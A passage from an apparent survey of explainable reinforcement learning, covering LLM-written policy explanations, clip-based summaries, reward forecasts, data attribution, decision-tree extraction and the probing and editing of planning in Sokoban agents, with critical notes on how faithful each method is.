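A language model can also score highly for fidelity by drawing on remembered knowledge. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain ordinary classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. They scored each explanation by whether it led to correct predictions of how changing the input would change the classifier's output. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for one that checked its claims against the classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The model without access did better because these classifiers mostly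 work the way a well-read person would expect. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the score of the model without access fell (to 0.60 in the paper's table, 0.68 in its text), while the other model's score hardly changed.

### Summarising a policy in words

A language model can also describe an agent's general behaviour. In *SySLLM*, by Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), a program first writes a short description of each observation, such as which objects are visible, and each action, such as moving forward. The language model receives the descriptions and rewards from 50 games and summarises them ten times. The program then keeps a summary whose meaning is neither the most typical of the ten nor the most unusual.

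The researchers applied SySLLM to seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and hazards. They then showed six graduate students about two minutes of video of each agent and asked them to write their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 81.4 per cent of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students agreed with 81.9 per cent of SySLLM's points, counting partial agreement as half. They all rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path".

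These are good results for descriptions of behaviour. But the students saw only what the agents did, so they could not confirm any claim about how a policy works. For example, one summary said that a short-sighted agent used a "right-wall method". An agent can move along walls without having learned a rule about walls, and nobody tested this one in a maze where an agent with the rule would move differently from an agent without it.

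In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred a summary written by a language model to a video of selected moments from the agent's play. Some liked the summary because it seemed to give reasons. One participant wrote that it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", although the language model had not been given any code.

Participants then tried to pick the summarised agent from three short videos. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between written and video summaries for any of the three agents, so the abstract's phrase "match or surpass" is right only about matching. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their choice.

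A later version of the work, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), adds two agents from Crafter. A game of Crafter can be too long for the language model to read at once, so the program splits the record into parts, and the model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. In a separate account of this research, *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (2026), Admoni concludes that the more abstract and fluent an explanation is, the harder it is to judge whether it is faithful. For example, "prioritises exploration" is harder to check against a recording than "opens the red door before the blue door".

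### Can language models judge the explanations?

Expert marking is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Belouadah and colleagues tested this by having three models mark 198 explanations from Lunar Lander, and took the majority mark. It matched the experts' mark for soundness in 76.3 per cent of cases and for fidelity in 72.2 per cent.

That sounds good, but the experts had given full marks for soundness to 148 of the 198 explanations and full marks for fidelity to 140. A judge that gave everything a 2 would have agreed with them 74.7 and 70.7 per cent of the time. A better measure is the weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.627 for soundness and 0.611 for fidelity. (The paper's abstract gives 0.77, which doesn't match its table.)

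The judges ranked the explaining models in much the same order as the experts, so they are reasonably good for comparing models on average. They were worse at recognising flawed explanations. They identified about two-thirds of the unsound ones and only 1 of the 12 that the experts had marked as partly sound. The share of unsound explanations they caught rose to 80 per cent when the researchers added explanations with deliberate mistakes, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

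Belouadah and colleagues found two causes of the borderline cases. Some judges treated small differences in wording as errors, such as "assists rightward movement" where the prompt had "increases". This problem largely disappeared when the judge and the explainer came from the same family of models, but using such a judge would unfairly favour explanations from that family. Judges also gave full marks to well-written explanations that were correct in some parts and vague in others. This bias is a particular problem because researchers use an independent judge partly to avoid being swayed by good writing.

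### Testing each sentence on the agent

A safer check is to run the agent. In Kim, Mun and colleagues' method, FAX, a language model drafts an explanation, splits it into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. Suppose one claim is that an agent in Crafter made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim.

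The researchers tried FAX on three Crafter agents with different rewards: one agent was rewarded for finding diamonds, one for collecting items, and one had a penalty for attacking monsters. An explanation based only on general knowledge of Crafter would fit all three, so an accurate explanation has to capture what is particular to the agent.

The test of faithfulness used 41 questions, such as why an agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword. For each answer, the language model Qwen3-32B wrote five predictions of what the agent would do in altered states if the answer were true. A program then ran the agent in those states and counted the correct predictions. FAX and the competing language-model methods also used Qwen3-32B.

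| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reflecting on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The unchecked explanations were almost perfectly fluent, but more than four-fifths of the predictions made from them were wrong. Giving the language model explanation tools or asking it to reconsider its draft hardly helped, but the explanations improved when their claims were tested on the agent.

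A score of 0.46 means that most predictions failed, but not that 54 per cent of the statements were false, because a prediction can also fail when the judging model draws the wrong conclusion from a true statement. Each explanation also had its own set of predictions, so one with simpler claims may have had an easier test.

FAX also has an advantage in this comparison because it checks its claims the same way the test does, by editing states and running the agent. The researchers acknowledge that they did not give a rival method the same number of extra runs to use in another way. A single edit can also wrongly refute a claim. If the agent was getting the pickaxe to collect both iron and diamonds, removing the iron might not change its behaviour, just as removing one of two ghosts that block a corridor leaves it blocked.

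Even so, this is a much stronger test of fidelity than an opinion about the text, because it compares each prediction with what the agent does. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) also checks its text against the agent. It links each action to a list of conditions on the state and measures how well the list represents recorded behaviour.

FAX can test claims easily because Crafter's state consists of named things that a program can edit. The other language-model studies also used named variables or written descriptions, not Atari screens. An explainer for Ms. Pac-Man would need an accurate description of each screen, and a checker would need a way to move a ghost or delete a dot, as Atrey and colleagues did with ToyBox.

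Kim, Mun and colleagues did not test whether FAX's explanations help people. Yang et al. (2026), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained a language model to explain agents' decisions, using rewards from a second model that imitates the variety of human judgements about explanations. Human evaluators and language models both predicted the agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of more conventionally trained models.

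## How can behaviour over a whole game be explained?

An agent that chooses an action on every fourth frame makes about 4,500 choices in a five-minute game of Ms. Pac-Man. Studying a saliency map for every choice would be impractical, and might still not show how the agent plays. Researchers have therefore tried showing a few well-chosen moments, forecasting the agent's rewards step by step, tracing its behaviour back to past experience, and measuring one habit at a time.

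### Clips of the moments that matter

A *policy summary* is a short selection of an agent's play that is meant to give a viewer an idea of the whole policy. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare it to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players. Their program looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. The importance of a state s is

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

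the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. In their experiments, the agent played 50 games while the program kept the five most important states so far. Each state became a clip of 40 steps, including 10 steps after it. The program also left a gap between selected states so that the clips did not overlap.

Suppose there is room for only two clips, and Ms. Pac-Man meets these three situations.

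| Situation | Highest Q-value | Lowest Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Ghost one square to the left | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Energy pill one square to the right | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The summary shows the ghost and the pill. Suppose a badly trained agent has a Q-value of 38 instead of 5 for walking into the ghost, and −10 instead of 29 for turning round in the corridor. The ghost's importance falls to 2 and the corridor's rises to 40, so the summary shows the corridor and the pill. But this agent's estimates for escaping and for being caught differ by only 2, so another small error would send it into the ghost. The faulty estimate that causes the agent's most dangerous weakness also keeps that weakness out of the summary.

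Amir and Amir note that weak agents may misjudge importance, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. They also point out that the formula depends on the worst action, which may be irrelevant when there are many actions and the agent would never consider the worst one.

The clips can also be repetitive. Suppose the original two show the ghost (importance 35) and the pill (20), and Ms. Pac-Man then meets another ghost on her right (33). The basic program replaces the pill, its least important state, so the summary now shows two ghosts. The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state only with the most similar one in the summary. That is the first ghost, which is more important than the new one, so the pill stays. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features.

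Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better agent.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, probably because it took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the diversity variant was significantly better than the basic program for comparing the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. It made no significant difference for the other pairs.

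People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. In the first experiment, people chose between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. These agents calculated Q-values as a weighted sum of seven features, without a deep network, so the study is not direct evidence about deep agents.

The clips show things the agent really did, but they can give a false impression of how it usually plays. Some participants rejected the 200-game agent because one clip showed a ghost catching it, though a single clip doesn't show how often that happens. One check would be to count how often the events in the summary happen over many games. Another would be to force the worst action in each selected state and measure how many points the agent loses. Amir and Amir did neither, but they recommend telling viewers how likely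 each state is.

*Know your Trajectory* (2025) scores whole stretches of play instead of single states. It calculates the importance of each trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) from the agent's value function, so the scores still depend on how accurate the agent's value estimates are.

### Clips from similar situations

A general summary may leave out moments like the one a viewer wants explained. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes the *dataset similarity explanation*, which shows recordings of what the agent did in similar situations. The recordings are made after the agent has finished training.

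The program stores 60,000 steps of play. For each screen, it compresses the responses of a hidden layer of the agent's network into a short list of numbers. It does the same for the screen in question, finds the stored screen with the closest list, and plays the 50 frames that followed it. It then finds a second clip from a different stretch of play, since the agent's play may, by chance, unfold in more than one way.

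Comparing the network's responses instead of the pixels helps make the explanation faithful to the agent, because two screens that look alike to a person may affect the network differently. But each clip still shows a different situation from the one it is meant to explain. Towers assumes that a fixed agent will behave similarly in similar states, which may not be true when two actions have nearly equal Q-values. To check, a researcher could restart the game many times from the original screen and compare the agent's actions and rewards with those in the clips. Towers instead asked 26 students for their opinions, and later tested the clips in the goal-identification study.

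Towers did measure the quality of a related explanation, which divides play into "skills" and shows an example of the skill the agent is currently using. If the skills are real, two examples of the same skill should have more similar action sequences than two examples of different skills. For skills in Breakout that Towers labelled by hand, such as moving left to hit the ball, the average similarity was 0.49 to 0.56 between examples of the same skill and 0.33 to 0.41 between examples of different skills.

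A program's labels did much worse. Examples of one skill it labelled scored 0.60 with each other but 0.64 with examples of another skill. The students still preferred clips based on such labels over saliency maps, so their preference is not evidence that the skills were real.

### A forecast for each step

Clips show what the agent did, and viewers must work out for themselves which rewards it was expecting. The time-based split by Ruggeri and colleagues shows these rewards for a limited number of steps, but can leave out a large later part of the Q-value. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, add that part as a remainder. Their *temporal reward decomposition* is

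Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + … + γ^(N−1) E[R_(N−1)] + E[γ^N R_N + γ^(N+1) R_(N+1) + …],

where R_n is the reward n steps later, E means the average over what might happen, and γ is the discount factor. The last term is the remainder.

In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The separate forecasts are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81). These forecasts show that the undiscounted rewards are equal and that the drone goes down because the coins come sooner.

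The network outputs N + 1 numbers for each action, and the agent takes the action whose numbers have the largest sum. The training target for the first number is the reward the agent has just received. For each number after that except the last, the target is the discounted value of the number one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward that is three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. For the last number, the remainder, the target is the discounted sum of the last two numbers in the next state's list.

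Training only the sum did not produce the right parts. This is unsurprising, since many different lists have the same sum.

Towers and colleagues added the decomposition to DQNs that had already learned to play, then trained them further. The table shows the scores with N = 25.

| Game | Original DQN | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
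| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The retrained agents scored 3 to 13 per cent higher, but the extra training may explain the gain, and each game had only one training run. Training was about 10 per cent slower than for an ordinary DQN.

With N = 40, the forecasts for one Space Invaders screen showed a reward every 8 or 9 steps. The nearer rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while the later ones were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. On a Seaquest screen, the predicted reward came slightly sooner for firing than for waiting, and after that the two forecasts were the same. The researchers also made a saliency map for each forecast in Breakout. The ball was brightest for a reward on the next step, and the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away.

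Forty steps are less than three seconds of play. The remainder shows how much reward the agent expects after that, but not when. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the remainder would make up about two-thirds of the Q-value if rewards arrived steadily.

These forecasts, like Q-values split by source of reward, determine the retrained agent's action but may be wrong. A researcher could check them by recording when the agent receives rewards over many games. Towers and colleagues instead showed selected examples and argued that these fit how each game works.

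The researchers also found that the new agents' Q-values were close to those of the original DQNs. This only partly supports using a retrained agent to explain the original, because a small difference in Q-values can change which action ranks highest. A better test would count how often both agents choose the same action.

### Which experience shaped the behaviour?

Forecasts show what an agent has learned to expect, but not which experiences it learned from. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) look for the experiences behind a decision in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories instead of by playing.

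One method groups similar trajectories into clusters and, for each cluster, trains a new policy on all the data except that cluster. It then compares the action each new policy takes in the state being explained with the original agent's action. From the clusters whose removal changes the action most, it chooses the one whose removal changes the overall data least, so that it is less likely to choose a cluster just because it contains a large share of the data.

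Retraining without a cluster of trajectories directly tests whether they influenced an action, but two networks trained on the same data can also choose different actions by chance. The result is therefore convincing only if removing the cluster changes the action more often than retraining on all the data does. Deshmukh and colleagues also claim that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision, but that would show only that the attributions match human expectations.

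Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a long trajectory may contain several kinds of behaviour. They therefore divide trajectories into shorter segments, group these into behaviours, and attribute each action to a behaviour.

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) also use short segments to explain agents with more than one objective. One of their agents controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that must balance speed against saving energy. They record the trained agent's play, cut it into segments of 20 steps and sort these into clusters. They then train one copy of the agent on all the segments and each of the other copies on all but one cluster. The table shows the returns when speed and energy saving were equally important.

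| Training data for the copy | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without cluster 0, the copy was 34 per cent better on speed and 15 per cent worse on saving energy. This fits the cluster's clips, which showed small, slow hops. The paper's discussion contradicts its own table by saying that removing the cluster saved energy and reduced speed. The clips from cluster 1 fit its result less well, because they showed faster strides but removing the cluster also increased speed.

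TREX uses recordings of the trained agent, so it shows which parts of the agent's play matter when training a copy, not which experiences originally shaped the agent. The copies are also not always accurate. In one test with a swimming robot, the original agent scored 51.3 on one objective, while the copy trained on all the data scored 69.8. Leaving out a cluster changed the copy's score by at most 19.5 points, so the copying error of 18.5 points was almost as large as the biggest effect. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They also report only one result for each copy, without the variation between repeated training runs.

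*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids retraining and applies to agents that learn while they play. It scores each recorded step of experience by comparing how that step pushed the network's weights during an update with the direction that would make a chosen action more likely. According to a summary in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), the same method can find records that harm the agent's return, and filtering them out can speed up learning. This supports the scores for overall performance, but repeating an update without the influential records would directly test them for a single decision. The scores also cover only one round of training, so they leave out any effect an experience has by changing what data the agent collects later.

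### Measuring a habit

Rachum and colleagues argue that explanations of single actions and explanations of whole policies both miss recurring behaviour. Their example is a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10 per cent of requests. Each choice may be acceptable by itself, and a description of the whole policy would include much that is unrelated to the fault.

They define a *behaviour measure* as any function m that turns a policy π into a number, with a larger number for a stronger tendency. A measure of tailgating, for instance, is

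m(π) = average of [1 − π(slow down | o)],

where o is one of a fixed set of observations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead, and π(slow down | o) is the probability of slowing down. For Ms. Pac-Man, a measure could be the average probability of moving towards a ghost on 100 chosen screens. A contrastive measure subtracts the probability of one action from that of another on the same screen.

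Because these measures depend only on the policy's action probabilities, a program can calculate how each weight in the network affects m. (A DQN's probabilities are almost all 0 or 1, so it would first need a smoother version, such as a softmax of its Q-values.) "Why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "why is m high?", and Rachum and colleagues propose adapting three existing methods to answer it:

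- The method in *A Snapshot of Influence* would identify training records that raised m.
- Shapley values would divide m among the features the agent observes.
- A method called COUNTERPOL would find the smallest change to the policy that brings m to a chosen level.

The researchers did not implement these adaptations, so nobody has yet tested whether the resulting explanations would be true. Researchers could test the first method by retraining the agent without the records the method identified and checking whether m falls. They could test Shapley values by hiding the most important features and measuring m again.

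They built a driving simulator for defining and measuring behaviours. They trained an agent with a penalty for crashing and rewards for driving fast and keeping to the right. It first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and staying in the right-hand lane. After about 4 million steps, it began to drive faster and crash more, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra crashes. To measure this tendency, they picked six situations in which turning left, turning right or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the agent's probabilities of taking those actions.

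The calculation is exact, but it may not measure the behaviour its name suggests. For example, the tailgating formula gives a high score to a driver who changes lanes instead of slowing down, but that driver may not be tailgating. Similarly, Rachum and colleagues point out that a measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead could miss a policy that waits until the gap is 10 metres before overtaking. Six hand-picked situations are also too few to represent every way of causing a crash. A researcher could test a measure by calculating it for many policies and comparing the results with how often each policy shows the behaviour in new games.

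## Can the agent's policy itself be read?

Most of the explanations so far are separate from the policy, so they can describe it wrongly. Researchers have tried to avoid this by replacing the network with a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree, or by working out what the numbers inside the network represent.

### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree picks an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball more than 5 pixels above the paddle?" Good trees are hard to learn by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network first and then copied its choices into a tree. A readable copy of this kind is a *surrogate policy*. Their method, VIPER, repeats four steps:

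1. The latest tree plays some games, and the program records the states it reaches. (In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.)
2. The program looks up the network's choice in each of these states and adds it to the data.
3. It draws a sample from all the data so far, in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
4. It fits a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, the method keeps the best tree. The trees have to play because their mistakes lead to situations the network never gets into. A tree that learned only from the network's games would not learn how to recover from them.

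The weight of a state in the third step is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

the gap between the state's value and the Q-value of the worst action. For an agent that always takes its best action, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In the earlier example, the gap was 35 with a ghost next to Ms. Pac-Man and 1 in an empty corridor, so the ghost state would be 35 times as likely to enter the sample.

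The weights keep the tree small, because it doesn't have to copy choices that hardly matter. To score a perfect 21 in Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, where a node is either a question or a final action. DAgger, an older method without the weights, needed 7,967. But the weights come from the network's own Q-values, so a danger the network underestimates gets little attention, as with HIGHLIGHTS.

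### The same score for different reasons

A copy can agree with the network on most moves and still play badly. Bastani and colleagues prove this using the example of a corridor. Suppose it takes ten moves to leave by either end. A side door near the left end leads to 30 points, and the right end is worth 29.5. The network goes left and takes the door. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network in 9 of the 10 states it visits, but it walks past the door and scores 0. A copy that always goes right agrees in 1 of 10 states but scores 29.5.

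VIPER's weights favour the copy that goes right. This makes sense if the tree will replace the network, but that copy would not explain why the network goes left.

The Pong result has a similar weakness. The network and the tree both scored 21, but the network saw the screen, while the tree received only the movements of the ball and its own paddle. It had no information about the opponent's paddle, which the Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues depended on. If the network that VIPER copied used the same shortcut, the tree reached the same score in a different way, and reading it would not reveal the shortcut. Bastani and colleagues do not report how often the tree and the network chose the same move. Madumal and colleagues measured agreement for the trees in their distal explanations and found that it ranged from 68 to 97 per cent.

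A copy can also have faults that the original network lacks. In a simplified Pong without an opponent, a 31-node tree kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games. A program that checks every possible start then found one, near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that start. After the researchers added one question at the top of the tree, the program proved that the tree never loses. They had designed VIPER to make such proofs possible, but the proof applies to the tree, not to the network.

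### How large a tree can people follow?

The table shows the size of some of VIPER's trees. An end point is a node where the tree stops and gives an action.

| Task | Nodes | End points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 2 | 200 out of 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 out of 250 |
| Atari Pong | 127 | 64 | 20 out of 21 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 out of 21 |
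| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 (network: 4,189) |

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a program can always list the conditions that led a tree to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. The Pong trees had at most 16 levels, so a reader could check a single move. Understanding the largest tree's strategy would mean keeping 385 paths in mind.

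There is no agreed limit on how large a tree people can follow, but it is probably low. The trees that Narayanan and colleagues gave people had at most 10 end points, and 36 of the 87 participants still failed the practice questions. By that standard, only the tree for balancing a pole is clearly easy to follow. Readers also have to understand the question at each branch, and one input to the Pong tree was the paddle's "jerk", the rate at which its acceleration changes.

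In Pong, gaining the last point made the tree six times as large, so the tree that scores 20 may be better for understanding the strategy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, so better methods can also help. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) trains the tree directly, because a copied tree plays badly when no tree can approximate the network well.

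### Objects and relations in place of pixels

A decision tree that tested individual pixels would be unreadable at any size, so readable Atari policies take a list of objects as input. The software *OCAtari* (2023) provides such a list. With objects, a policy can also consist of logical rules, as in the method NUDGE. For example, a rule might be "go left if a ghost is close and on the right".

Delfosse and colleagues built their readable agents, SCoBots, from three parts. The first lists the objects in the game and their properties, which the researchers read from the console's memory, almost without error, in their tests. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate relations such as distances and speeds. The third is a small network that learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER then turns it into a decision tree. At one moment in the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers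 right because the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

The relations matter because each question in a tree compares one number with a threshold. "Is the ball above the paddle?" takes one question if the tree receives the vertical distance between them, but many if it receives only their two heights. Without the relations, the tree agents got worse in 6 of 9 games. Agents that kept the small network got clearly worse in only one game, because a network can calculate distances from the positions it receives.

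After the same fairly short training, SCoBots with human guidance had higher average scores than ordinary deep agents in seven of the nine games, all except Freeway and Boxing. Experts guided the SCoBots by removing irrelevant features and sometimes adding rewards. The paper counts Boxing as a success, but its table supports this only for SCoBots without guidance. In Skiing, SCoBots without guidance did no better than the deep agents.

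The Pong agent's tree exposed the shortcut described earlier. The agent compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

Reading the tree showed how that one agent played, but only suggested that other agents might play the same way. The researchers confirmed this by hiding the opponent's paddle in the test described earlier. New SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects played well whether or not it was visible. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same reliance on the opponent by training a network with very few connections. In a custom version of Pong, a network with 37 parameters scored 21.

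A readable policy can still be a poor one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that object-based agents coped better when a game's appearance changed, but still relied on shortcuts that failed when its behaviour changed. Lists of objects also omit some information the agent needs. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to find its way through a maze that their concepts don't describe.

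### Concepts and rules supplied by people

In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the neural network but make it use named concepts. Their agent, Concept-PPO, divides the screen into small patches, masks those that seem irrelevant and assigns the rest to concepts such as "alien" or "laser". A second network, trained on frames that people had labelled, corrects these assignments while the agent learns.

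The agent's preference for action i is

Σ_c γ_c β_c,i,

where γ_c is the average weight of concept c over all the patches, and β_c,i is how strongly that concept favours the action. The explanation shows where each concept's weight falls on the screen. Since the weights determine the action, there is some reason to think that the explanation is faithful.

But the β values are the same for every screen, and γ_c is an average over the whole screen, so the ball's position can affect the action only by changing the weights. The weight for "ball" might be larger because the ball is high on the screen, not because it matters more. The paper's proof of fidelity doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that lowering a concept's weight never brings the agent's choices closer to what that concept alone would favour.

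Concept-PPO scored higher than an ordinary agent in five of six Atari games and about the same in Pong, though the researchers tested each agent on only five plays of each game. In a study with 30 people, the objects that Concept-PPO seemed to focus on exactly matched the ones people considered important in Pong and Space Invaders, while the overlap in BattleZone was two-thirds. More than 70 per cent of the participants preferred its explanations to those of three older methods.

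These results show that the training worked, since its purpose was to make the explanations match human labels. They are not evidence of fidelity, and the study did not test whether people could predict what an agent would do. The preference question also favoured Concept-PPO, because it defined a good explanation partly as one that links regions to predefined concepts, which saliency maps do not do.

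Logical rules can also describe a network without replacing it. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, use a program that searches for rules that fit an agent's recorded behaviour. People first define the terms that the rules may contain. The researchers then propose four measures:

- *Activation rate* is how well the rules for an action match what the agent does.
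- *Feature coverage* is how much each feature contributes to the decisions.
- *Syntactic distance* and *semantic distance* are two ways of measuring how far apart two sets of rules are, for example at different stages of training.

The activation rate measures agreement separately for each action, so it can show that the rules describe some actions well and others badly. The distances can show that a policy has changed even though its return has not. However, rules that fit recorded behaviour can still give the wrong reason for it. For example, a rule that mentioned the ball would almost perfectly fit the behaviour of a Pong agent that actually follows the opponent's paddle. The researchers tested their measures on a road junction, a warehouse and a game between opposing agents, but not on Atari.

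### What the activations contain

Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers that its layers produce for a given screen. *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) did this for DQNs using t-SNE, which draws each state as a point and places states with similar activations close together. The points formed clusters. A cluster shows that the network processes the states in it similarly, but somebody has to look at the screens and guess what those states have in common.

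A *probe* tests a specific guess about what information a network's activations contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a lightweight classifier, often a logistic regression, used to predict a chosen property from those activations. If a simple classifier can predict the distance to the nearest ghost, for example, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

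A network's activations may contain information that the agent doesn't use. Suppose that a Pong network tracks only the opponent's paddle. A probe that predicts the ball's height from the activations would still be very accurate, because the paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height. To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the agent's actions change as expected.

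### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent had learned to plan despite having no built-in way to simulate future moves. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

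Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes to predict, from the 32 numbers at one square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that these events would never happen. They did far better than similar probes that received the board itself, and their combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, which suggests that the network was still improving its plan.

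A probe has a list of 32 numbers, w, for each possible answer. To edit the plan, the researchers added such a list to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w.

They designed levels with a short and a long route, added "never" along the short one, and added the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random numbers of similar size.

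| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often succeeded too, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can deter the agent from taking it. A success rate of 56 per cent would therefore mean little without a comparison to random edits. The edits based on probes did much better than the random ones, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probes found.

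Accurate prediction from a layer does not by itself show that editing the layer will work. In another of their agents, which has nine layers, probes for box movements were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits at layer 6 were much more successful. The researchers suggest that several layers contain the plan but only one can change it.

### How the plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design without using probes. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. The researchers inspected each of the network's 96 channels and found 59 that represent future movements. For example, one channel has a high value wherever the network plans to push a box to the right. They could not interpret 21 of the others.

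Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe. Editing the agent channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for a probe. They conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". That conclusion is too strong for box movements, where the probe did almost as well.

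Each path channel has a clear meaning, so the researchers could work out from the weights how the plan forms. Some weights start a path at each box and each target. Others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

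The agent prefers short routes, apparently because the first path to connect a box to a target wins, and that is usually a short one. The network doesn't seem to compare lengths, which would be hard to tell from the agent's behaviour. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths, so that longer paths would hold together, and an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 one. Successful changes like these are better evidence for an explanation than its plausibility, because a wrong explanation would probably not have suggested them.

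### Beyond Sokoban

Sokoban suits these methods well because the board is a grid, the network's layers have the same grid, and each move affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues got similar results from a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary network, although they had to make the edits four times as strong.

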